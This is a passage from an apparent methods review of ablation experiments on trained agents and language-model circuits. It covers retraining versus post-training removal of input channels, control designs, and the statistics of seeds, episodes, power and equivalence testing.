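These agents had learned to use their previous action, which was part of their input, as another form of memory. An agent could avoid a kind of work, see at the next step that it had avoided it, and keep avoiding it. Maass removed this memory by setting the previous actions to zero as well. Agents trained with gradients then lost 46 per cent of their machines, but agents from the cross-entropy search still lost none. By elimination, Maass concluded that the cross-entropy agents were using the pain signal itself as memory. The signal is present only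 for work that the machine has just done, so it also records the last action.

During retraining, the fleet can replace the part labelled "memory" with another way of retaining what happened. It needs some way to do this, but which substitute it finds depends on the optimiser. Retraining without a component can therefore show that the component is replaceable even when the function it normally performs is essential.

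Taking inputs away can also make learning easier. In a version of the floor layers' world with sudden knee injuries, Maass trained agents without the memory and two summaries of past pain. They worked for 46.9 years on average, compared with 46.3 for agents with all the inputs. Maass suspects that the smaller input was easier to learn from. If so, the result is not evidence that memory does harm.

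All these results come from simulations by a single author, Maass, who lists ten limits. The most serious is that the 4.4-year gain depends on workers being free to kneel as much as they like. When Maass capped kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened the average career by about a year, and 44 per cent of workers lost years. The simulated workers also spend more of the day loading their knees than real floor layers do. Maass chose the variation in wear resistance without direct data, and varying it gives gains from 3.1 to 5.6 years.

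### The two designs in other agents

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026), a preprint on how a network might come to represent its own influence on the world, uses the two designs for separate questions. A small recurrent network predicts a four-channel signal, and its actions alter one of the channels. Ye trained the network with and without an extra input, a trace of its actions that serves as a simple form of proprioception. Without the trace, a probe of the network's internal state recognised only 12.3 per cent of the moments just after the network had stopped acting. Ye reports that adding the trace made this information readable. The comparison shows what the network can learn to represent when it has this input, but not whether the trained network depends on it. The result is not very surprising, because the trace itself carries information about recent actions.

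Ye tested whether a trained network used its knowledge of the current action by setting the predictor's action input to zero while the action continued to affect the signal. If the prediction error rises sharply, the predictor was relying on that input, regardless of how well another network might have learned to predict without it.

In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an input channel only by retraining without it. Their system monitors a finished π0.5 robot policy and helps it recover from problems by forecasting the results of three options: carrying on, moving the head camera for a better view, or planning a new path for the arm. They trained a version of the forecaster that received the images but not the channel describing the planned camera position. In 60 simulated episodes with a hidden or displaced object, the success rate was 21.7 per cent without this channel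 and 30.0 per cent with it. With a hidden object, the rates were 16.7 and 26.7 per cent.

These differences amount to five episodes out of 60 and three out of 30, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Wen and colleagues also trained the full forecaster a second time to see how much the results varied between training runs. Each version ranked the options by how much progress they would bring, and the correlation with the true ranking was 0.268 for the original, 0.161 for the second full version and 0.185 for the version without camera positions. On this measure, repeating the training made more difference than removing the channel. However, the forecasts of both full versions changed clearly with the choice of option, while those of the version without camera positions hardly changed.

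Another of their ablations shows one input substituting for others. A forecaster trained with neither the camera positions nor the arm's step-by-step movements ranked the options about as well as the full versions, with a correlation of 0.216. It still received the arm's total displacement, which also describes the planned path.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding*, applied both designs to the same system, BrainVLA. It uses a robot policy to turn recorded brain activity into movement, and the policy also receives images and the current position of the arm or fingers. One dataset comes from people controlling a robot arm, and the other from monkeys moving their fingers. The researchers ran closed-loop tests of the system in a simulator. The table gives success rates in per cent.

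| Version | Arm | Fingers |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 77 | 100 |
| Retrained without vision | 52 | 44 |
| Finished system, vision removed | 29 | 3 |
| Finished system, vision and position removed | 11 | 43 |

Removing vision from the finished system lowers its success rate by 48 points on the arm tasks and 97 on the finger tasks. When the system is retrained without vision, the losses are 25 and 56 points. The retrained system still succeeds on the finger tasks nearly half the time, even though removing vision after training makes them look almost impossible without it.

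The last row helps to explain the difference. On the finger task, success is 3 per cent when only vision is removed, but rises to 43 per cent when the position input is removed too. Much of the damage therefore came from how the trained system responded to position readings without images, much as removing a second connection rescued the Space Invaders agent. A system that receives neither input also lacks vision, so the best system without vision must score at least 43 per cent. The retrained system scores only slightly more, at 44 per cent.

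The retraining may also have been incomplete. Jin and colleagues normally adapt the robot policy to the task first, using images, and then freeze it while they train the network that reads the brain activity. If they did the same for the version without vision, only that network could adapt to the missing images. Retraining the whole system might reduce the loss further.

### Choosing a design

To predict what a deployed robot will do when its camera fails, the experimenter should remove the camera from that robot, because a robot retrained without a camera would never have had to cope with losing one. Claims about how a particular agent divides work among its channels should also be tested on that agent, because a newly trained agent may divide the work differently.

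A manufacturer deciding whether to fit a camera needs to compare an agent trained with the camera to one retrained without it. The drop in performance from removing the camera after training would exaggerate its value whenever other sensors could take over its job. Researchers need the same comparison to claim that a task requires a channel, because only retraining gives the agent a chance to develop a substitute.

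A poor score after retraining does not prove that no substitute for the channel exists, because the new agent may be badly trained. Two quick checks can reveal this, one scoring the original agent with the channel removed and the other scoring a simple strategy that never uses the channel. If the new agent does worse than either, as Maass's floor layers did against a fixed schedule, part of the measured loss comes from the training rather than the missing channel.

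## What else could explain the drop in performance?

In any ablation design, a drop in performance doesn't show why the agent did worse without the channel. Suppose the foraging robot crosses its corridor in 90 per cent of episodes with its camera and 30 per cent without it. The obvious explanation is that it avoids obstacles by sight, but the camera may supply thousands of the network's input values and the smell sensor only one, so the robot may simply have lost most of its input. The software that blanks the image might also delay the commands to the wheels.

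To choose between such explanations, the experimenter needs a control, which is a comparison for which they predict different results.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss of this size does harm | Remove random sets of equal size | Random sets do as much harm |
| Any change to the agent does harm | Make a similar change that leaves the suspected cause alone (a sham) | The sham does as much harm |
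| The method itself favours some channels | Apply it to a channel without information, or aim it at the wrong channel | The score changes just as much |
| The test cannot detect specialisation | Run it on an agent with a known specialisation (a positive control) | The test finds nothing there either |

A positive control matters most when the experimenter finds no selective loss, because an insensitive test would give the same result. Even with these controls, the experimenter still has to choose the replacement value carefully, since an unfamiliar input can also lower performance.

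### Random sets and other tasks

Random sets are most common in research on language models, which have hundreds of parts to draw from. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this selection in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from a random set:

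necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of intact model

If the model scores 90 per cent intact, 81 per cent with the random set removed and 36 per cent with the circuit removed, the necessity is (81 − 36)/90 = 0.5. The random set had the same number of parts as the circuit and the same mix of types. The mix matters because some parts are much larger than others. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, whole blocks of neurons made up about 4 per cent of all parts but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. An unmatched random set would have contained mostly attention heads, which are smaller.

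For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the random set. This rules out general damage from losing that many parts, but it doesn't show that the circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani therefore also removed the circuits of the other five tasks and calculated

specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits

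The gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the contributions were estimated. For example, removing the circuit for addition harmed another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. The circuits had beaten the random sets largely because they contained parts that every task needs. The random sets came only from outside the circuit, so they tended to miss those parts.

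Building the circuits from individual neurons instead of larger parts raised the gap to 29.4 or 26.8 points. These circuits were much more specific but described each task less completely. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. Whether a part of a network looks specialised can therefore depend on how finely the experimenter divides the network.

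Even if ablating a set does more damage than ablating random sets, that set may not be the only one that matters. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. Suppressing the output of the heads that responded most selectively to the token marking the start of a text did far more damage than suppressing random sets of the same size. But a second set, with only 13 of 254 heads in common with the first, did at least as much damage when suppressed. If the researchers had tested only the first set, they might have concluded that it was where the model handles the start of a text.

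When an agent has only two sensors, the experimenter can't remove random sets of sensors for comparison, but can disturb an equal amount of input elsewhere. Beylier and colleagues did this in Breakout when they recoloured the wall and score display as well as the bricks. Testing the agent on a second task also helps, as it does for circuits.

### When the control creates the difference

A badly chosen control can produce the difference that researchers want to explain. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026), a preprint by one independent author, reports an example with agents evolved from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain.

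A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. Park compressed the published connectome of an adult fly into 512 groups of neurons, plus 1,000 cells from the part of the brain where flies learn about smells. This network controlled a simulated agent that searched a square arena for food by smell, sight and taste. The arena had four versions, in which the predator either stayed still or pursued the agent and toxic food was either present or absent. An agent's fitness rose by 0.04 for each bite of good food and 0.3 for surviving to the end, and fell by 0.25 for each toxic bite. Populations of 512 agents evolved for 600 generations, with ten random seeds.

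To test whether the fly's wiring was a good starting point, Park also evolved agents from randomised wirings. One standard method shuffles the targets of each group's outgoing connections. The other swaps targets between pairs of connections, so each group also keeps its number of incoming connections. Late in evolution, Park blocked smell in copies of the best agents and tested them in the same worlds as the intact ones. The table includes two more controls, which randomised only the network's interior. "Direct links" is the share of the smell neurons' output that goes straight to descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.

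| Starting wiring | Direct links | Fitness lost without smell |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 0.012% | 0.03 |
| Shuffled throughout | 10.7% | 0.68 |
| Swapped throughout | 10.6% | 0.64 |
| Shuffled in the interior only | 0.011% | 0.17 |
| Swapped in the interior only | 0.010% | 0.10 |

The first three rows suggest that something about the organisation of a fly's brain leads agents to rely less on smell. Losing smell lowered the shuffled agents' fitness by the equivalent of 17 bites of food, and the connectome agents' fitness by less than one bite. The randomised agents relied more on smell and less on sight, but they were not more fragile in general, which could otherwise have explained the difference. Blocking sight harmed the connectome agents more than the shuffled and swapped ones, by 0.11 and 0.20 respectively, and setting the interior connections to zero reduced every group's fitness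 by a similar share, between 18 and 23 per cent.

The reason was a side effect of the randomisation. In the connectome, a signal from the smell neurons typically crosses three connections to reach a descending neuron. When Park randomised all the connections, about a tenth of the smell neurons' output went directly to descending neurons, and this could evolve into a quick reflex for steering towards food. Sight already had many direct links to descending neurons in the connectome, and randomising reduced them.

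The interior-only controls avoid this side effect. They keep every connection that leaves a sensory group or enters a descending group, and replace about nine in ten of the others. Agents evolved from them lost only 0.17 and 0.10 without smell, and neither loss differed significantly from the connectome's 0.03. Most of the apparent effect of the fly's wiring on the use of smell therefore came from the links between senses and movement.

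### Adding the links to the fly's wiring

If direct links cause agents to depend on smell, adding them to the connectome should have the same effect. Park added them by choosing one connection from a smell group to a group X and another from a group Y to a descending group, then swapping their targets. The smell group then connected to the descending group, and Y to X. Repeating this raised the share of direct links to about the level in the swapped network without changing how many connections any group had.

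After evolution, blocking smell reduced the modified agents' fitness by 0.99, compared with 0.15 for agents with the unmodified connectome. The 0.15 differs from the 0.03 in the table because it comes from separate runs in only two of the four arenas. With all senses working, the modified agents were fitter by 0.44, an effect that appeared in every seed. Since blocking smell reduced their fitness by 0.84 more, they must have been roughly 0.4 less fit than the unmodified agents without smell. They had apparently given up part of another strategy in coming to rely on smell.

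Park also removed the direct links from the swapped network. Its loss without smell fell from 0.84 to 0.58, still far above 0.15. Direct links are therefore enough to make connectome agents depend heavily on smell, but they don't fully explain why the randomised agents do. Routes with two connections may account for some of the remaining dependence, because the reverse swap left them in place.

Park then raised the minimum share of direct links to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent. Average fitness rose from 2.37 without added links to 2.54, 2.69, 2.75 and 2.93. The loss from removing smell also rose, from 0.28 to 1.26 with a stationary predator and from 0.08 to 0.95 with a pursuing one. Fitness did not clearly differ between these shares at the start of evolution, so the benefit came from how evolution used the links.

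A dose series alone cannot rule out general disturbance as the cause, because a larger dose also requires more swaps. Park therefore made a sham version with 101 swaps, close to the full dose's average of 98.5, in connections that neither started at smell nor ended at a descending group. Full-dose agents were fitter than sham agents by 0.53, so the number of swaps could not explain the effect.

This sham had two weaknesses. Park had predicted that it would barely change fitness, but it raised fitness by 0.14 in one arena and may have lowered it in the other. It also did not change the connections at the edges of the network, which the full dose had to alter. Disturbing those connections might have been enough by itself to cause the drop in performance.

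A second sham tested this by rotating the targets of three connections instead of swapping two:

| Before | After adding a direct link | After the second sham |
|---|---|---|
| Smell → X | Smell → descending | Smell → W |
| Y → descending | Y → X | Y → X |
| Z → W | Z → W | Z → descending |

The sham changes the same two connections at the edges but creates no direct link from smell. To avoid creating one, it must also change a third connection, and Park chose one of similar strength. With as many rotations as the full dose had swaps, the sham agents differed in fitness from the unmodified ones by only 0.007. Agents with the full dose were fitter than the sham agents by 0.60. This is strong evidence that the direct links themselves caused the gain in fitness.

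Blocking smell lowered performance by 1.18 with the full dose and by 0.35 with the second sham. In the earlier dose series, it lowered the unmodified connectome's performance by about 0.18 on average. The sham may therefore have slightly increased dependence on smell without affecting fitness, although the figures come from separate runs.

### How firm are these results?

Park registered the measures and predictions before each experiment, so readers can see which predictions failed. The primary measure for comparing the connectome with the randomised wirings was fitness averaged over the whole of evolution, and the connectome did not differ detectably from any of them. Differences appeared only at the last test, in generation 550, a secondary measure. There, the connectome agents were 0.22 behind the shuffled agents and 0.20 behind the swapped ones, but their difference from the interior-only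 controls was within the margin Park had set for equivalence.

One of the leads also failed to replicate. In the arena with a stationary predator and no toxic food, agents with a shuffled interior led the connectome agents by 0.26 in the first ten seeds. In ten further seeds, the connectome agents were slightly ahead, by 0.03. The fully swapped network went from 0.40 ahead to 0.10 behind in the same arena. Differences in a single arena with ten seeds are evidently unreliable in this simulation, even when they are statistically significant.

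The effect of adding direct links is better supported. It appeared in all ten seeds of the first experiment and again in the runs with the second sham, where the gain was 0.61. However, all the evidence comes from one compressed connectome in one kind of simulated world, where a short reflex from smell to movement is useful, so it does not show how much a real fly depends on smell.

### An inert channel and a misdirected change

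Shams and random sets test the effect of changing something else in the network. The method may also treat the channels unevenly. To check this, the experimenter can give the agent a channel with no useful information and remove it in the same way as the others. Any drop in performance must then come from the method. Xie's simulated participants provided a test of this kind. Deleting rewards that had no influence on their choices still impaired the Transformer's predictions.

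An inert channel can carry a constant, but the network may use that constant as a bias term, so changing it could reduce performance. Random noise is probably a better choice for ablation, because training discourages the network from using it.

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, used both an inert channel and a misdirected change. Their agent searched a small grid for food and water while monitoring its hunger, thirst and suffocation. A fourth channel, the inert one, reported a constant. The agent used active inference, forming beliefs about its body and the world and choosing actions that should produce the observations it prefers.

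The experiment varied each channel's precision κ, the probability that a reading was correct. The four precisions had to share a fixed budget:

κ₁ + κ₂ + κ₃ + κ₄ = 2.6

One agent divided its precision budget evenly among four channels, giving each 0.65. The other gave 0.90 to the channel for the need it estimated to be most urgent and about 0.567 to each of the other three. Across 11 layouts, with 32 seeds for each, the even agent survived 19.9 per cent of episodes and the selective agent 41.4 per cent. The experiment moved precision between channels without removing any, so it does not show what an agent would lose without, for example, its sense of hunger. But as with an ablation, the effect could come from the particular channel that was changed or from the fact that any channel was changed at all.

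Both agents had the same total precision, so that cannot explain the difference in survival. Grimbly and colleagues tested whether any uneven division would help by building a third agent that gave the 0.90 to the least urgent channel. It survived less often than the even agent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10.8 to 18.1 per cent. An uneven division is therefore not enough to improve survival.

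The misdirected control led to a different conclusion about learning. Grimbly and colleagues measured how accurately each agent had learned what its hunger readings meant after 750 observations. The selective agent scored 0.629, the misdirected agent 0.524 and the even agent 0.299. The misdirected agent therefore had most of the selective agent's advantage over the even agent, even though its precision went to the wrong channel. Without this control, researchers could easily have credited the whole advantage to attending to the right need.

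The inert channel complicates the survival result, however. Its urgency was fixed at zero, so the misdirected agent probably gave it much of the extra precision. Hunger received an average precision of 0.586 in this agent, which means the agent favoured it only about 6 per cent of the time. Whenever the inert channel had the 0.90, the three real needs shared only 1.70, compared with 1.95 in the even agent. The misdirected agent may therefore have died more often partly because less of its precision went to real needs. Restricting its choice to the three real needs would give a fairer test.

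### Different circuits, same function

Even with good controls for damage, researchers can mistake a difference between two circuits for a difference in what they do. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this phantom specialisation. They gave five Pythia language models a copying task. The model saw a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and had to produce D. The rule was always the same, but the researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common.

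For each band, an algorithm searched for the connections needed for the task. It replaced each connection's signal in turn with one from a prompt without the repetition, and discarded the connection if the output hardly changed. The researchers also included a mixed set of words and ran every search three times, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit did the task better than all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because random connections need not form a path from input to output.

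In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, since only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. Circuits also differed between bands, and those for rare words were bigger in the four larger models, so the variation could look like specialisation by frequency.

To test what the differences did, Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all the circuits shared and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by an average of 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. The connections selected for one band's words were therefore almost as useful for other words.

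Redundancy can explain this. If a model has two routes for copying a word, the algorithm can discard either one, but the other then becomes essential. Small differences between prompts may determine which route it discards first. The resulting circuits contain different connections but do the same job.

A slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a circuit's own band remained across the five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their replacement signals, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But zeros left the larger models almost unable to do the task, so any difference would have been hard to detect. With average values, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was 4.8 to 6.9 points in the three largest models. The evidence is therefore strong against a large specialisation by frequency but doesn't exclude a small one.

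### A known specialisation as a test of the test

The finding that circuits transfer between bands would mean little if the method always gave that result, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token in the prompt indicated which one applied. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier copy of a token in the prompt and give the token that followed it. Under the second, it had to look up the final token's partner in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

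Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used direct ablation to check whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six models, removing the attention heads from the last three of the four layers impaired copying and spared the memorised answers, while removing the blocks of neurons from those layers did the reverse. This double dissociation established the specialisation without relying on the method they wanted to test.

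They then applied the same search to these six models. A circuit from one search worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same rule, but the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Those connections scored −0.06 on a scale where 1 means they help the other condition as much as their own, compared with 0.81 to 0.97 for the word-frequency bands. The method can therefore detect specialisation when it is present, at least in small models with two clearly separate routes.

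It is harder to say how well the test would detect partial specialisation, because the two rules depended on almost entirely different parts, which made them an easy case. A comparable positive control for a foraging robot would be a robot trained with food hidden from its camera and obstacles that have no smell, so that it has to find food by smell and avoid obstacles by sight. The experimenter could then weaken the specialisation in steps, by making more of the food visible each time, and find out when the test stops detecting it.

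## How many agents and episodes does a reliable result need?

Controls can rule out systematic causes of a drop in performance, but not chance. Training may happen to have produced a robot that depends unusually heavily on its camera, or the episodes without the camera may happen to have been harder. Training more robots guards against an unusual robot, and running more episodes guards against an unusually hard set, so a reliable result needs both.

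### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis, meaning what the experimenter counts as one independent observation, depends on the claim. "This robot needs its camera" is a claim about one agent, so the unit is the episode and the experimenter needs many episodes with that robot. If the claim is about a training method, such as "Robots trained in this way come to need their cameras", the unit is the agent. The experimenter then needs many robots from different training seeds, because even a thousand episodes with one robot give only one example of what the method produces.

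Suppose the experimenter trains *n* agents, measures the loss from removing a channel over *m* episodes with each, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

Var = σ²(agents)/*n* + σ²(episodes)/(*nm*)

Here σ(agents) is the standard deviation of the true loss across agents, and σ(episodes) is the standard deviation across episodes with the same agent. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far the measured average tends to be from the true one. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.10 between agents and 0.40 between episodes.

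| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.029 |

If 500 episodes are divided among five agents, running 100 times as many episodes hardly reduces the standard error. Dividing the original 500 among 20 agents reduces it by about 40 per cent.

People often mistakenly treat the 500 episodes from five agents as 500 independent observations. This gives a standard error of 0.40/√500 = 0.018, which is far too small. An average loss of 0.08 is less than two standard errors, but this mistake makes it look like more than four.

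*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured these sources of variation separately. Each agent had to find a red ball in a small grid while seeing only the part in front of it. Some agents used an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step, and the others used a network without memory. Over 30 training seeds, the LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0 per cent of test episodes and the agents without memory in 58.9 per cent. Replaying the trained agents with new random numbers showed that chance during testing explained 25 per cent of the seed-to-seed variation in this gap. The rest came from differences between the trained agents, which only more agents can average out. Detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points would take 11 pairs of agents, and a gap of 5 points would take 43. Testing each agent three times would lower the 43 pairs only to 36.

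For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, however, chance during testing explained 76 per cent of the variation, and the replays changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM agents. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learned the task would take 93 pairs, or 46 with three evaluations each. An ablation study has the same weakness if it counts an agent as "dependent" on a channel whenever the loss passes a threshold.

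Results also vary with the test maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of agents if the claim covers only the 64 maps in the test. A claim about new maps requires 178 pairs, or fewer if the experimenter also tests on more maps.

### How many agents are enough?

A power calculation gives the number of agents an experiment needs in order to detect a difference of a given size. For two separately trained groups, such as full agents and agents retrained without a channel, the usual formula is

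*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

Here, *n* is the number of agents in each group, σ is the standard deviation between agents, and Δ is the true difference. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to training runs that varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

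Small groups of runs can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, split into two groups of five. A t-test showed a clear difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer explained how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test or a bootstrap interval. They also showed that the calculated risk of error can be wrong when the data don't meet a test's assumptions.

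Researchers still usually used three to ten runs, mostly because training takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results. They found that a reliable median score took 50 to 100 runs, although many researchers had assumed that 20 or 30 were enough. They recommended reporting an interval instead of a single number, and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and varies less than the median between sets of runs.

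Some newer studies use many more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares its methods over 50 shared seeds. Even if all 50 agents reach a goal, the 95 per cent interval for the share of future agents that would reach it runs from 92.9 to 100 per cent. By the same formula, five successes out of five give an interval from 57 to 100 per cent. If all five robots in an experiment need their cameras, the training method might still produce such robots only three times in five.

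### Comparing agents on identical worlds

In a post-training ablation, the experimenter can test the same agent in the same worlds with and without the channel, then analyse the differences. If the scores in the two conditions have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is

Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the variance is a quarter of what it would be with unrelated worlds, so the experimenter needs only a quarter as many episodes. Park matched the connectome agents' worlds by resetting the random-number generator before each batch. In a closed loop, though, the match weakens as soon as the ablated agent moves differently, which lowers the correlation.

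Researchers can also pair retrained ablations by training both versions from the same seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat such runs as independent and so discard the variation they share. But sharing a seed helps only if the two scores are correlated. Removing an input can change the shape of the network, and then the same seed may not even produce the same starting weights.

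### Which method fits which comparison?

| Method | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Each agent has a score in both conditions | Ten robots with and without smell |
| Mann–Whitney test | The two groups contain different agents | Full robots and robots retrained from other seeds |
| Fisher's exact test | Each agent falls into one of two categories | How many agents in each group need self-hearing |
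| Permutation test | The experimenter can shuffle labels that would be interchangeable if the channel had no effect | Any measure, including a dissociation index |
| Cluster bootstrap | The result needs an interval, and each agent has many episodes | The average loss over ten robots |
| Cliff's delta | The result needs a measure of how far two groups overlap | Full and retrained robots |

The Wilcoxon test ranks the agents' losses and gains by size, then compares the total rank of the losses with that of the gains. The Mann–Whitney test ranks the scores of both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

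Among Nunley's evolved callers, 22 of the 47 that call during a threat depend on self-hearing, compared with 5 of the 49 that call from safety. Fisher's test can check whether this dependence is linked to when the agents call. If the two kinds of agent were equally likely to depend on self-hearing, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about once in 12,000 cases. Each agent counts once in this test, however many episodes it ran.

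A cluster bootstrap resamples whole agents because the agent is the unit of analysis. From ten robots, a computer draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the episodes of each robot it draws. It calculates the average loss, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Resampling individual episodes would wrongly treat them as independent.

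Resampling cannot show variation that a small sample happened to miss. Agarwal and colleagues resampled runs separately within each game and found that the resulting intervals were too narrow with three runs. *CRAX* (2026), which compares training methods on simulated control tasks, reports two tasks where the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

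Cliff's delta compares every agent in one group with every agent in the other:

δ = (pairs where the first agent scores higher − pairs where it scores lower) / all pairs

Five full robots and five retrained robots form 25 pairs. If the full robot scores higher in 22, lower in 2 and the same in 1, then δ is (22 − 2)/25 = 0.8. Adding agents usually shrinks the *p*-value but doesn't systematically change δ. However, δ ignores the size of each difference and can reach 1 even if every full robot is only slightly better, so it should be reported alongside the average loss.

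### The smallest possible p-value

With few agents, a test may be unable to produce a significant result. If removing a channel has no effect, each agent's score is as likely to rise as to fall, so *n* agents have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of rises and falls. The two most extreme are all scores rising and all scores falling, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value in a Wilcoxon test is 2/2ⁿ.

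| Agents | Smallest *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With five agents, the *p*-value can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if every agent's performance collapses without the channel. With ten agents, a *p*-value of 0.002, as in several of Park's experiments, means that all ten changed in the same direction, but not that the change was large.

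Testing several channels requires more agents, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction limits the risk of any false alarm to 5 per cent. With four channels, the experimenter sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The next table shows invented results from eight robots.

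| Channel removed | *p*-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.0078 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Smell | 0.0156 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Touch | 0.0391 | 0.0250 | No |
| Joint angles | 0.3125 | None, because the procedure has stopped | No |

Touch would have counted as significant in a study of that channel alone. Seven robots would have been too few for any of the four channels, because the smallest possible *p*-value with seven is 0.0156, which is above the first threshold of 0.0125. A study of four channels therefore needs at least eight agents, and more if some agents might not show the effect.

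A double dissociation doesn't need this correction across its two comparisons, because the experimenter claims it only if both come out as expected, and requiring both makes a false alarm less likely.

### When removing a channel seems to do nothing

Every dissociation includes a claim that removing a channel does not affect one of the tasks. Researchers often support this claim with a non-significant test result, but the test may have had too little data to detect an effect, and a Wilcoxon test with five agents can never reach significance. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which is one of their reasons for preferring intervals to significance tests.

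An equivalence test can support a claim that an effect is absent. Before the experiment, the experimenter sets a bound on how large a change would be too small to matter. For the foraging robot, this might be 5 percentage points in either direction. The data support absence if the 90 per cent interval for the change lies entirely within the bound. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the bound, each at the 5 per cent level.

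| Average loss | 90 per cent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | Any loss is too small to matter |
| 1 | −8 to 10 | Undecided |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | There is a loss, but it is too small to matter |
| 12 | 8 to 16 | There is a loss that matters |

The first two rows show the same average loss and neither result is significant, but only the first supports the claim that removing the channel does not impair performance on the task.

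Park used an equivalence bound of 0.10 fitness units to compare the fly connectome with wirings randomised only in the interior. For the version with swapped connections, a bound of 0.05 would also have shown equivalence. For the shuffled version, the interval ran from −0.096 to 0.002, so a bound of 0.075 would not have. Park chose the bound after the first experiment had shown that direct links were associated with differences of at least 0.20, but before calculating any equivalence interval. This is less strict than choosing the bound before any data exist, but much better than choosing it to fit the interval.

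The equivalence result applies to fitness, not to how much the agents relied on smell. The effect of blocking smell did not differ significantly between the connectome agents and either interior-only group, but the larger of the two differences, 0.11, exceeds 0.10. The groups may therefore differ somewhat in their dependence on smell.

A difference can also be significant and still too small to support a claim. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that the LSTM would have to beat a memory-free network of the same size by at least 15 points when that network also received the current time step as an input. The LSTM led by 3.3 points, which was significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.041 after Holm's correction) but far below the threshold. The original 25-point gap was reliable, but it came mostly from the LSTM's ability to keep track of time, which mattered because episodes had a time limit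 and later successes earned less.

### Choosing a channel and testing it on the same episodes

An analysis is circular if the experimenter uses the same episodes to choose a channel and to test it. Suppose a network has 20 internal channels, none of which has any role, and the experimenter measures the loss from removing each one with an independent standard error of 4 points. On average, the largest of the 20 measured losses will be about 7.5 points by chance. An experimenter who picks that channel and analyses the same episodes again will find the same loss, but the expected loss on fresh episodes is zero.

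Testing on new episodes is enough to support a claim about one agent, but a claim about a training method also requires testing new agents. This is harder with internal channels, because channel 55 in one agent doesn't correspond to channel 55 in another. The experimenter has to use a fixed rule to choose a channel in each new agent, then test that channel on episodes that were not used to choose it.

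Selecting the best scores creates the same bias as selecting the channel with the largest loss. Agarwal and colleagues found that the study introducing the CURL algorithm had reported a maximum score instead of the score at the end of training. CURL had appeared to be better than an older algorithm, DER, but when they scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

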